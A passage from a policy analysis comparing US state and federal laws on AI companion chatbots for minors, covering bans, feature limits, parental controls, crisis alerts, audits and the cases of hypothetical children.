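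Supporters of the ban can reply that these teenagers would still have helplines, school counsellors and general-purpose chatbots. This is a stronger argument about advice than about comfort, because the amended definition could cover a chatbot that responds to emotional disclosures. If Leila, the 17-year-old whose stepfather hits her, told ChatGPT what happened, a company worried about a $250,000 fine might make the chatbot end the conversation. The bill would be easier to defend if it expressly allowed chatbots to comfort a child in danger and direct her to help.

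### Parents who disagree

ITIF also objects that parents would have no say. The GUARD Act does not allow for parental consent, so a mother who had seen a companion help her son could not register an account for him. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child.

Supporters can answer that many parents don't know what their children do with chatbots, and that consent may amount to clicking a box. If most parents gave in to their children's pleading, the daily argument would return and the companies would keep their young customers. As a compromise, state legislators have considered bills that would have protected minors from manipulative features unless a parent consented. Public Citizen's tracker lists twelve such bills, none of which had become law by May 20, 2026.

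Under a ban, a father could probably still verify his own age and hand his son the phone. That would be a bad substitute for formal consent, because the son would get the adult version of the companion, while a consent rule could require a version suited to his age. The evidence of harm is not yet strong enough to justify overruling parents on every companion at every age under 18.

### Teenagers who move to something worse

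If companions were banned, some teenagers would look for an app that ignored the law. Its maker might be a small foreign company with weaker filters and no crisis protocol, which American regulators might struggle to reach. Supporters can reply that a law covering every company would leave teenagers fewer alternatives than Character.AI's decision did, and that many casual users wouldn't bother to search for one.

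Both claims are plausible, and the ban's effect depends on how many teenagers move to another app and how much worse that app is. If a share *m* of users moves to a product that is *k* times as harmful, and everyone else stops, the ban reduces total harm only if *m* × *k* is less than 1. A ban would therefore increase harm if more than a third of users moved to a product three times as harmful, but would reduce it even if most moved to one that was only slightly worse. This calculation leaves out any benefits and assumes that all users face the same risk. The most attached teenagers are probably both the most vulnerable and the most determined to find a replacement, so a ban could reduce total harm but fail to protect them.

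Researchers could have estimated *m* from Character.AI's restriction if they had followed a group of its young users before and after November 2025. A legislature planning a ban could arrange such a study before the law takes effect.

### Losing a companion overnight

A ban poses a risk to children who are already attached to a companion that it would not pose to future users. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Character.AI's decision but warned that some children might feel as if their best friend had died, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. She said that researchers had associated some suicidal behaviour with abrupt loss, and she asked California's health department to warn parents. The department did not respond when KQED asked whether it would.

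KQED also reports that Sewell Setzer became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One family's experience cannot show how often losing a companion endangers a child, but it is reason enough to plan for the possibility.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which wants minors to stay off AI companions, told KQED that Character.AI should have ended their access more gradually and helped distressed users see a clinician. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that recommends giving users notice, support and a copy of their conversations when a companion relationship ends. A copy might have mattered to Olga Lopez, who was upset about losing her memories.

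The risk of abruptly cutting off children who are already attached to a companion is a reason to phase in a ban, but a weak reason to reject one, because waiting would let more children become attached. A law could close companions to new users under 18 immediately and give existing users several months of shrinking daily limits. The GUARD Act's 180-day delay leaves time for that, but the bill doesn't require companies to use it, so a company could leave a 14-year-old's access unchanged for the whole period and then freeze her account.

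## Age-appropriate access: limits on features, time and memory

A state can also let minors keep using chatbots but require companies to change the product. For example, a 14-year-old could keep her account, but her companion could no longer tell her that it missed her, or would stop answering after two hours. California and New York enacted laws of this kind within seven weeks of each other in 2026. California requires companies to take reasonable precautions and lets parents relax some limits, while New York forbids a list of chatbot behaviours outright and does not let parents waive any of the prohibitions.

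### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the law, reports that legislators developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and passed it unanimously. James's office will enforce the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. It can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data.

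The law covers far more than products sold as companions. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used, fits that definition, so the law probably covers it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that confirms this reading.

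The exemptions are narrow. They cover any chatbot that a company uses internally. They also cover public chatbots for customer service, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. A tutor that can discuss only algebra might qualify, if helping with algebra counts as technical assistance. Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that an open-ended tutor doesn't become exempt just because a student uses it for homework.

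The law's start date is in some doubt. The text gives January 1, 2027, as does Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Bot Mutiny mentions a news report that gives June 1 and notes that the governor's approval memo could change the date. A company that relied on the later date would take a considerable risk.

### California's default settings

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. That definition is narrower than New York's, but legislators who named the law after Adam Raine presumably meant it to cover ChatGPT. Its main limits start on July 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit minors must give them these default settings:

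- persistent memory is off
- push notifications are off
- one continuous session lasts at most an hour
- the child can spend at most two hours a day on all of the company's companion chatbots together

Only a parent can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's. Parents must also be able to block a child under 16 completely. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from behaving in 14 listed ways, such as simulating romantic interest in a child. Parents can't switch these protections off. The law also covers audits and alerts to parents.

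Sixteen- and 17-year-olds face looser rules on memory. They may reopen an old conversation, provided the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also seems to let companies turn memory on for this age group if they have effective safeguards to stop memory from weakening other protections. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that memory be off by default.

SB 1119 replaces part of SB 243, the milder law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, SB 243 was the first companion chatbot law with protections specifically for minors, and it lets injured users sue. SB 1119 deletes the special duties that SB 243 gave companies towards users they know are minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, and most California laws take effect on January 1, so minors in the state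 will apparently have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. Companies must still have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The table sets New York's twelve banned features beside the closest rules in California.

| New York bans features that | California's closest rule |
|---|---|
| Suggest the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
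| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
| Express personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when asked | No rule on opinions; no requests for money to keep the relationship going |
| Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
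| Raise the user's emotions without being asked | No encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default |
| Deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine | Regular notices that it is AI |
| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | None |
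| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | No encouraging these, or serious harm to others |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No discouraging the child from telling an adult or professional about a health or safety concern, and no encouraging the child to hide use |
| Put engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or suggesting the child should return often |
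| Produce sexually explicit material | No obscene material or sexual abuse material |

New York's law sets no time limit on use. But an earlier state law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to notify users regularly that they are talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

The two laws differ most in how they treat a chatbot that breaks a rule only occasionally. In California, a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures. New York's law covers features that produce a banned reply "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected reply could make a company liable. Suppose a chatbot sends minors in New York a million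 replies a day and 99.99% of them comply. If each of the other 100 counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. The company could argue that the law bans design features and doesn't cover a stray compliment caused by a fault. The attorney general is also unlikely to sue over one compliment, but companies would be relying on her and her successors not to.

California's penalties are smaller, at up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. But a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue for damages, while in New York only the attorney general can enforce the new law. An earlier version of New York's bill would have let users sue for punitive damages, which The Business Council of New York State objected to in its opposition memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

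### Five conversations under the two laws

Suppose both laws are in force and cover the same general-purpose chatbot, which knows that each of these users is a minor.

Maya, who is 12, pastes an essay about the Dust Bowl into a chatbot, which replies, "This is wonderful. You're a gifted writer." California requires praise to be proportionate, so the reply is lawful if the essay is very good but may be unlawful if it is poor. New York bans "flattery" without defining it, so calling Maya gifted might be unlawful there even if she is. Telling her that her second paragraph clearly explains why the soil blew away is probably safe, since it describes what she did. Popular AI reports that an earlier draft referred only to flattery that took priority over the user's safety. Since legislators removed that condition, a court might conclude that they meant to ban harmless flattery too.

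Tom is 10 and told a chatbot last week that he has dyslexia. Today it remembers, so it keeps its sentences short and offers to read the next passage aloud. New York appears to forbid this because the chatbot is using health or personal information from an earlier session. The ban applies even if the information helps Tom and his parents want the chatbot to use it. But it covers only information acquired "from the user", so a teacher might be able to enter the dyslexia in the chatbot's settings instead. California would probably allow the chatbot to remember, because its definition of persistent memory excludes information needed for preferences such as educational settings. If that exception didn't apply, Tom's mother could turn memory on.

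The same rule could make a chatbot less safe. Brinsa describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. California's definition excludes information needed for a child's safety, which seems plainly better.

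Amira is 15 and asks the chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln so that she can interview him for a history project. "I was born in a log cabin in Kentucky," it begins. Read literally, New York's law bans this reply because it suggests that the chatbot is a real person. The company could argue that, in context, the reply suggests only that the chatbot is playing a part she asked for. A cautious company would have the chatbot describe what Lincoln would probably have said, which is duller but teaches much the same history. California forbids a chatbot from claiming that it is itself human or has emotions, so it could probably express Lincoln's grief for his son lawfully if it has made clear that it is acting. Both laws would forbid the chatbot from courting her, even in character.

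Noah is 11, and his grandmother died on Sunday. He writes that he can't stop crying, and the chatbot replies, "I'm here for you." New York might treat that reply as implying a personal relationship or as an emotional appeal. Its ban on bringing up a user's emotions probably doesn't apply, since Noah brought them up himself. In California, the question is whether the chatbot encourages him to rely on it for emotional support. "You can always come to me" is harder to defend than a single "I'm here for you," which seems closer to ordinary politeness.

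Neither law seems to prevent the chatbot from telling Noah that losing a grandmother is very hard and asking whether someone at home could sit with him. Such a reply resembles the plainer style that most children in the study by Kim and colleagues liked less. Noah might find it cold and stop writing, or it might prompt him to go to his father.

Suppose Ben, who is 16, asks a chatbot whether Antigone was right to defy Creon. California has no rule about opinions, but in New York the chatbot can't reply, "I think she was", because the state's ban on chatbots giving personal opinions applies even when the user asks for one. It could still say that many readers side with Antigone and explain why, so Ben would lose little. The ban makes more sense if he asks whether to drop a friend, since a personal opinion could sound like advice from someone who knows them both, but the law treats the two questions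 the same way.

### How well the limits match the suspected harms

Supporters can argue that these laws remove what seems dangerous and leave what is useful. If companions harm children by never disagreeing with them, a limit on flattery addresses the cause. Limits on memory and on claims to have feelings address attachment, and time limits address the loss of time with friends. A child can still get help with chemistry under all of these limits. Some of the behavior they restrict seems to have no value to a child. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo for the New York bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user casts them aside, which makes the child feel guilty and stay longer.

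Both laws go further than that, and neither lets parents approve an exception for a particular behaviour. Daniel, the 14-year-old with an innocent romance on a companion app, would lose it in both states. New York's law would probably also end his chats with any character that seems human or alive, including a pirate captain. Brinsa reports the Future of Privacy Forum's observation that New York's 2025 law defined AI companions partly by their unsolicited emotional questions, and the new law bans such questions with minors. An app that can't ask how a child feels, remember yesterday's quarrel or imply a relationship can barely serve as a companion, so New York's ban on these features is close to a ban on companion apps and carries the same risk of taking comfort away from isolated teenagers.

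The evidence that changing features will help is indirect. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, the type of conversation made no average difference to adults, which is a reason to doubt that small changes in style will matter much. But the trial didn't vary flattery or memory, which might matter more, especially to a 13-year-old who uses a chatbot for a year.

Some limits are worth having even without a trial. A child loses almost nothing when push notifications are turned off, since she can still open the app whenever she likes, and the company can't interrupt her to bring her back. The same is true of the rule against asking her to spend money to keep a relationship going. Memory is a harder case because tutoring chatbots need it too. California's approach of switching it off, with exceptions for safety and education, fits the evidence better than New York's near-total ban on using personal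 information from earlier sessions.

The memory rules protect privacy less than politicians have suggested. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But the law restricts the use of old information in conversation, so a company could comply while still storing it. A California State Assembly analysis, apparently of an earlier draft of SB 1119, describes an "ephemeral mode" that would have permanently deleted conversations within 48 hours. The final law doesn't include that mode.

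### Time limits, breaks and reminders

California's two-hour limit would hardly affect tutoring like that in Sierra Leone, where pupils used Gemini for roughly two hours a week, but it would affect the young Character.AI user who reported spending 13 hours a day on the app. If heavy use causes the harm, these are the right effects.

However, the limit doesn't separate homework from companionship. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, two hours of chemistry revision would use up a 17-year-old's whole allowance. Leila, whose stepfather hits her, would then have no chatbot to write to that night. The law makes no exception to the time limit for a child in distress, and only a parent could extend it. Legislators could fix this by letting a chatbot continue long enough to put a frightened child in touch with a person who can help.

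Children can also get around the limit. Each company counts only the time spent on its own chatbots, so a child could spend two hours on one company's app and then two on another's. The one-hour session limit may be even weaker. The law doesn't specify how long a child must wait between sessions, so a company might let them start a new one immediately.

The British government plans to require breaks for under-18s who use chatbots and to restrict sexually explicit features to adults. A required break resembles California's session limit, and its effect would depend on its length. Five minutes might be enough for a child to notice how late it is, but probably won't lead them to see more of their friends. The restriction on explicit features is easier to justify because it addresses a harm already documented in chat logs and doesn't stop a child from getting help with French.

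The existing trials provide little evidence on whether a daily limit would work. If the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial fared worst because unhappy people use chatbots more, a limit would not make them happier and would take away something they turn to when they feel bad. Giving up AI altogether is a much bigger change than a two-hour limit, yet it reduced ChatGPT users' loneliness only slightly in the trial that tested it.

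A limit that affects only heavy users should be tested on heavy users. Suppose 5% of teenagers who use companions exceed two hours a day, and the limit improves their well-being by 0.3 standard deviations. The average improvement across all users would be 0.015 standard deviations, and by the usual sample-size formula researchers would need about 70,000 teenagers in each group to detect it. If they recruited only teenagers who exceeded the limit, they would need about 175 in each group. Companies could easily run such a trial before July 2027 by offering the limit to a random half of those who volunteered with their parents' consent.

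Reminders can tell children that they are talking to an AI or prompt them to take a break. California requires companies to repeat the first kind during long conversations. That could help Ella, who is 9 and may believe that her stuffed rabbit misses her. It will probably help teenagers less, since young Reddit users grieved for companions that they knew were artificial. A reminder to take a break gives a child who has lost track of time a chance to stop, even if she knows she is talking to an AI. But she can ignore it, and the most attached children are probably the most likely to ignore it.

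California's SB 1119 applies the strictest settings by default, so they protect even children whose parents have never heard of the app. These children would get no protection if a parent had to turn it on. But a 17-year-old whose parents refuse to help, or who cannot safely ask them, has to live with settings meant for someone much younger.

### Whether companies will exclude minors anyway

Business groups argue that New York's law will keep minors away from useful tools. The Business Council, which represents employers, wrote in May that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from tools that are becoming essential, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council wanted the state to first see how the 2025 companion law worked. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring tools,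 homework help and coding assistants, Brinsa reports.

These groups have an interest in weaker rules, and the Tech Oversight Project accuses the industry of having "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in one state after another. But Tom's case shows that their warning about tutoring has some basis in the text. Exempting every general-purpose chatbot would be a poor remedy, since it would also exempt ChatGPT when a teenager confides in it. It would be better to exempt particular uses, such as remembering a learning difficulty, in any product.

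Whether a company shuts minors out will depend partly on how many use its product. New York's law requires a company to check that a user is an adult before offering any of the restricted features. A company that already runs this check can exclude minors at little extra cost and avoid building a second version. A companion app with few young users might well do that. A company whose chatbot millions of students use for homework would lose more users by excluding minors, and it could instead offer everyone the restricted version until they prove their age. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 suggests that at least one large company expects to be able to serve minors under California's rules.

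Unclear rules could also lead companies to make the restricted version worse than the law requires. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that can't tell whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" counts as flattery may stop its chatbot from saying anything kind, even to a child who has just told it that someone is hurting her.

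Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because if New York listed the exact phrases that count as flattery, companies would use others. California's "disproportionate to the context" is also vague, but a company that has tried to comply faces less risk under it. New York could keep its absolute bans on sexual material and encouraging self-harm, where companies should not need much room for error, and adopt a reasonable-measures standard for flattery, opinions and emotional language.

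The attorney general can clear up part of the problem without new legislation, because her office can make rules for enforcing the law. Those rules could explain what counts as flattery and when a session ends. Allowing a tutor to remember a boy's dyslexia for a week would probably require the legislature to amend the law.

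## Monitoring by parents, companies and auditors

Even under the limits that California and New York have set, a child can get into serious trouble with a chatbot without anyone noticing. Monitoring is meant to prevent that. It can mean a parent reading a child's chats, a company scanning conversations for signs of suicide risk, or an auditor checking whether the company's safeguards work. A family may welcome one of these and object strongly to another.

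### What parents can control

A parent can supervise a teenager's use of ChatGPT only if the teenager agrees to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then switch off features such as voice, image generation and memory. The parent can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. The parent cannot read any conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

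ChatGPT filters sensitive content for teenagers by default, but parents have to turn on most of the other protections. By default, no quiet hours are set, memory is on in most places, and OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. Some controls are also easy to get around. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that a teenager could leave study hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message.

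The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119 reports that Meta gives parents daily time limits and summaries of chats, that Snap lets them restrict its My AI chatbot, and that xAI protects the settings of its children's mode with a PIN.

Figures on how many families use these controls are hard to find. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that similar controls on social media have done little for most families, who find them confusing or never turn them on, but it gives no number. Pew's survey of parents and teenagers suggested that many parents cannot link an account because they don't know it exists. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) notes that teenagers without a linked parent still get ChatGPT's teen settings, but nobody receives alerts about these teenagers.

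From July 2027, SB 1119 will require companies to promote their parental controls and to test every two years whether parents and children can find and use them. It doesn't require companies to publish how many families use them, although that number would be easy to report and would show whether the controls matter.

### What parents notice and what they miss

Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared how parents and teenagers write about young people's use of AI companions. They started with 3.2 million Reddit posts from six communities for parents and two for teenagers, dated between January 2023 and July 2026. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 1,628 relevant posts, only 139 of them from the parenting communities. A second model labelled the uses, risks and benefits mentioned in each post, and the researchers checked its labels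 on 100 posts against those of two people.

| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI replacing time with people as a risk | 9% | 9% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

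Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what someone outside the conversation can see. A mother can see that her son is awake at two in the morning, and a sexual message stands out if she scrolls through his chats. But a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks ordinary, so she is likely to miss that he now takes every quarrel to a chatbot. Teenagers also complained that chatbots promoted ideal body shapes, a concern no parent in the sample mentioned.

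The explanation is plausible, but the study counted what people wrote about, which may differ from what they saw. A father who knows that a chatbot comforts his daughter may see no reason to ask strangers about it. Parents often post because they have just found something alarming, and some of these parents were writing about much younger children. The percentages are also rough because the study had only 139 parents' posts. These problems can't easily explain the sevenfold gap over sexual content, but the gap between 31% and 19% is less certain.

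In the posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, parents described restricting use in 39% and supervising it in 37%, mostly by reading chat logs. Only 3% of posts described using a chatbot with the child. One parent knew that her daughter was deleting chats. The researchers conclude that parents should talk to their children about what they get from chatbots, and they reject more invasive monitoring.

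### The CHATBOT Act

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would give parents much more access than OpenAI does. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in April with one other Republican and two Democrats. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account controlled by a parent. A teenager would need a parent's verifiable consent. The parent could withdraw consent at any time, and the company would then have to disable the account.

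As introduced, the bill would let a parent with a family account read a full record of the child's conversations and use software to analyse them. The parent could also limit time, switch off notifications and purchases, and decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child has told it. Family accounts would be optional for teenagers, but the company would have to keep design settings at their most protective level for any teenager without one. Products that only teach would be exempt, so a maths tutor that can't discuss anything else would probably remain available to everyone.

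The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended version of the CHATBOT Act and sent it to the full Senate (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). The session took place on August 5 (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). Cruz said the amended bill would also require companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and to notify the parents of those with a family account (*Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*).

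The bill would also produce some of the missing evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a National Science Foundation study of how chatbots affect children's relationships and social development, and a report by Congress's auditors on whether family accounts work.

EFF opposes the bill, calling it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), which was written before the committee's amendments. The bill's sponsors can fairly reply that it leaves the important decisions to parents. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* reports that, in the same committee session, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer memory for their child's chatbot.

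Mullin's objection is stronger for families who want to give a teenager some privacy. Suppose a couple trust their 17-year-old daughter, want her chatbot to remember her university applications, and think her conversations are her own business. To change the settings, they need a family account, which also lets them read everything she writes. They can promise not to look, but she can't check. If they refuse the family account, she gets the strictest settings. Congress could solve this by letting parents change settings without access to conversations, as OpenAI already does.

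The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* says that companies would have to collect more sensitive data under the bill. The bill doesn't require anyone to show government identification, but a company could hardly confirm a parent's consent without learning something about the parent.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that would require companies to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians would receive safety alerts and a summary of the child's use, and could block particular characters. A summary could show a father that his son spends three hours a night with one character without revealing what they discuss, which seems a better compromise than a full transcript.

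### How a company detects a crisis

OpenAI's software flags exchanges that may indicate self-harm and sends them to specially trained staff (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*). If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI alerts the linked parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it doesn't quote the conversation.

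In July, OpenAI said it would tell parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). In August, the company added alerts about eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Detection helps only if someone acts on it. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The California State Assembly's analysis reports that OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told the police. She had since opened another account.

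To judge such a system, parents would need to know how many crises it misses and how many of its alerts are false. OpenAI warns in its guidance that alerts "may not identify every concern" but gives neither figure. The best outside evidence comes from Common Sense Media, which ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but none of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total number of alerts in its headline and reports that OpenAI disputes the findings.

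Some of the 450 prompts may not have justified an alert, so the two alerts they produced don't establish a miss rate. The system may also be designed to wait for a pattern, since one bleak remark could be a joke or a song lyric. But if alerts do depend on an account's history, a child who opens an account during a crisis will not trigger one. The testers also found that after the launch, the chatbot failed to direct the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Common Sense Media's institute takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, so it has no obvious financial motive to exaggerate.

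A hypothetical example shows why missed crises and false alarms both matter. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 100 of them go through a serious crisis in a month. Software that catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 teenagers in crisis and 999 who are not, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. If human reviewers then dismissed 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones, parents would receive 81 real alerts and about 50 false ones, while the families of 19 teenagers in crisis would receive none. The reviewers would also have read private conversations of about 1,000 teenagers who were not in crisis.

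### What California requires in a crisis

The final text of SB 1119, published by GovBuddy, gives a company two options when it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. It can notify a linked parent, provided that this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. A company could therefore comply without ever alerting a parent, by always choosing the helpline. The June version would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of serious harm.

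If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, whether or not the accounts were linked. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help the family find out what happened.

The choice between parent and helpline is sensible, because a helpline can respond at once and a parent may be asleep. But the word "determines" weakens the duty, which never arises if the company's software misses a crisis. The law separately requires a crisis protocol with timely referrals. A company with very poor detection could be breaking that rule, but someone outside the company would have to discover how poor the detection was.

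### What auditors and courts can find out

SB 1119 gives part of the monitoring to auditors. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, explain how it tested for them and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Companies with chatbots already on the market need an independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years. The auditor examines whether the company has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards. A good audit could reveal that a chatbot's memory was on when it should have been off, or that nobody had measured how often the crisis software fails.

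The company need only publish a high-level summary of the audit. It must send a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can demand the whole report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The June draft would have required annual audits and given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but legislators removed both provisions. A federal bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would require annual audits with published summaries, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

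Many companion apps will be exempt from audits for years, because the requirement doesn't apply until 2032 to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. At Character.AI's starting price of about $8 a month, an app would need more than five million year-round subscribers to reach that level. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but some of the most intense companion relationships are on their products.

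Even a thorough audit is unlikely to detect slow developmental harm. An auditor can see what a chatbot wrote to a 13-year-old, but not whether she is worse at keeping friends at 16 than she would have been without it. Finding that out would take a comparison group and years of follow-up. The law also gives auditors little reason to look for such harm, because it counts psychological harm only if it is severe, foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A slight loss of social skill across a million children would not qualify, and serious harm to an unusually vulnerable child might not either. The June draft required companies to consider how risks differ by developmental stage and to draw on data from actual use, but the final law has neither requirement.

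Auditors could still report warning signs, such as how many 13-year-olds reach the two-hour limit every day, how many write after midnight, and whether use keeps growing. Researchers could use these figures to decide which children to study, although the figures would not prove harm.

Private lawsuits are also better suited to sudden harm than to gradual harm. A child can sue over a violation of the rules on crises, default settings or forbidden behaviour, but not over a careless risk assessment or a missing audit. Emotional harm counts only if it is "serious emotional distress". The parents of a boy whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt himself could use the chat log as evidence. A young man who reached 20 without close friends would have to prove that a particular violation caused his loneliness, which nobody could do with the evidence now available. Lawsuits can still help other children by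 forcing companies to disclose documents, as they did with Meta's internal research.

### When the parent is the danger

These arrangements would affect Leila, the 17-year-old whose stepfather hits her, in very different ways. With ChatGPT's current controls, she can refuse to link her account to her mother's. She can also end an existing link, but her mother will find out. Her mother still can't read what she has written, and OpenAI does not list an alert for violence at home.

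California's law would mostly protect her. Reports of a violent stepfather don't trigger its alert, and if she threatened to hurt herself, the company could connect her to a helpline without telling anyone at home. However, if her account is linked, the company must warn her that it may notify a parent about "potential risks" to her safety. That warning is broader than the company's duty to notify, and she might reasonably conclude that she shouldn't mention her stepfather. The duty to notify after serious self-harm also lacks the exception for dangerous parents. A company might argue that notifying her mother wasn't "practicable", but legislators should have repeated the exception.

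The CHATBOT Act as introduced would be the worst of these for Leila, because its sections on consent and family accounts make no exception for a parent who endangers the child. Her mother could refuse consent, withdraw it later, or open a family account and read everything Leila had written about the violence.

### When a teenager stops confiding

Suppose Hannah, who is 15, has been telling a chatbot that she skips meals. Her father doesn't know this when he links their accounts, and she learns that he may receive alerts. She might decide to talk to him, but she might also stop mentioning food or move to an app that nobody scans, and then neither her father nor the company could tell from her chats that she was getting worse.

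Nobody seems to have measured how often teenagers react in each way, but those rates could matter as much as the quality of the software. If the software alerted parents to half of the crises teenagers wrote about, but three in ten teenagers in crisis stopped writing because of the alerts, only 35% of crises would lead to an alert. The teenagers who stopped would also lose the chatbot's referral to a helpline. Giving parents full transcripts would probably silence more teenagers than rare alerts would, because teenagers would have a reason to censor everything they write.

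Companies could count how often teenagers raise sensitive subjects before and after their accounts are linked to a parent's, without showing anyone's messages to researchers. But families choose when to link accounts, often after a crisis, and the crisis itself could change what teenagers discuss. A trial that randomly varied the kind of alert parents receive would be more convincing.

Letting teenagers choose an adult to be alerted might help both girls. OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact whom it can notify if they seem to be at risk of suicide, but teenagers can link only to a parent or guardian. If 16- and 17-year-olds could choose an aunt or a school counsellor instead, Leila's alert would go to someone safe. A younger teenager like Hannah could add a second adult alongside her father, and she might keep writing if she had chosen one of the people who would be alerted.

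## Checking ages and preventing evasion

A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot company she is 22 gets no parental alerts or time limits, even if the law requires them for minors. To follow any rule that treats minors differently, a company must either check the ages of all its users, including adults, or give everyone the version meant for children.

### How companies check ages

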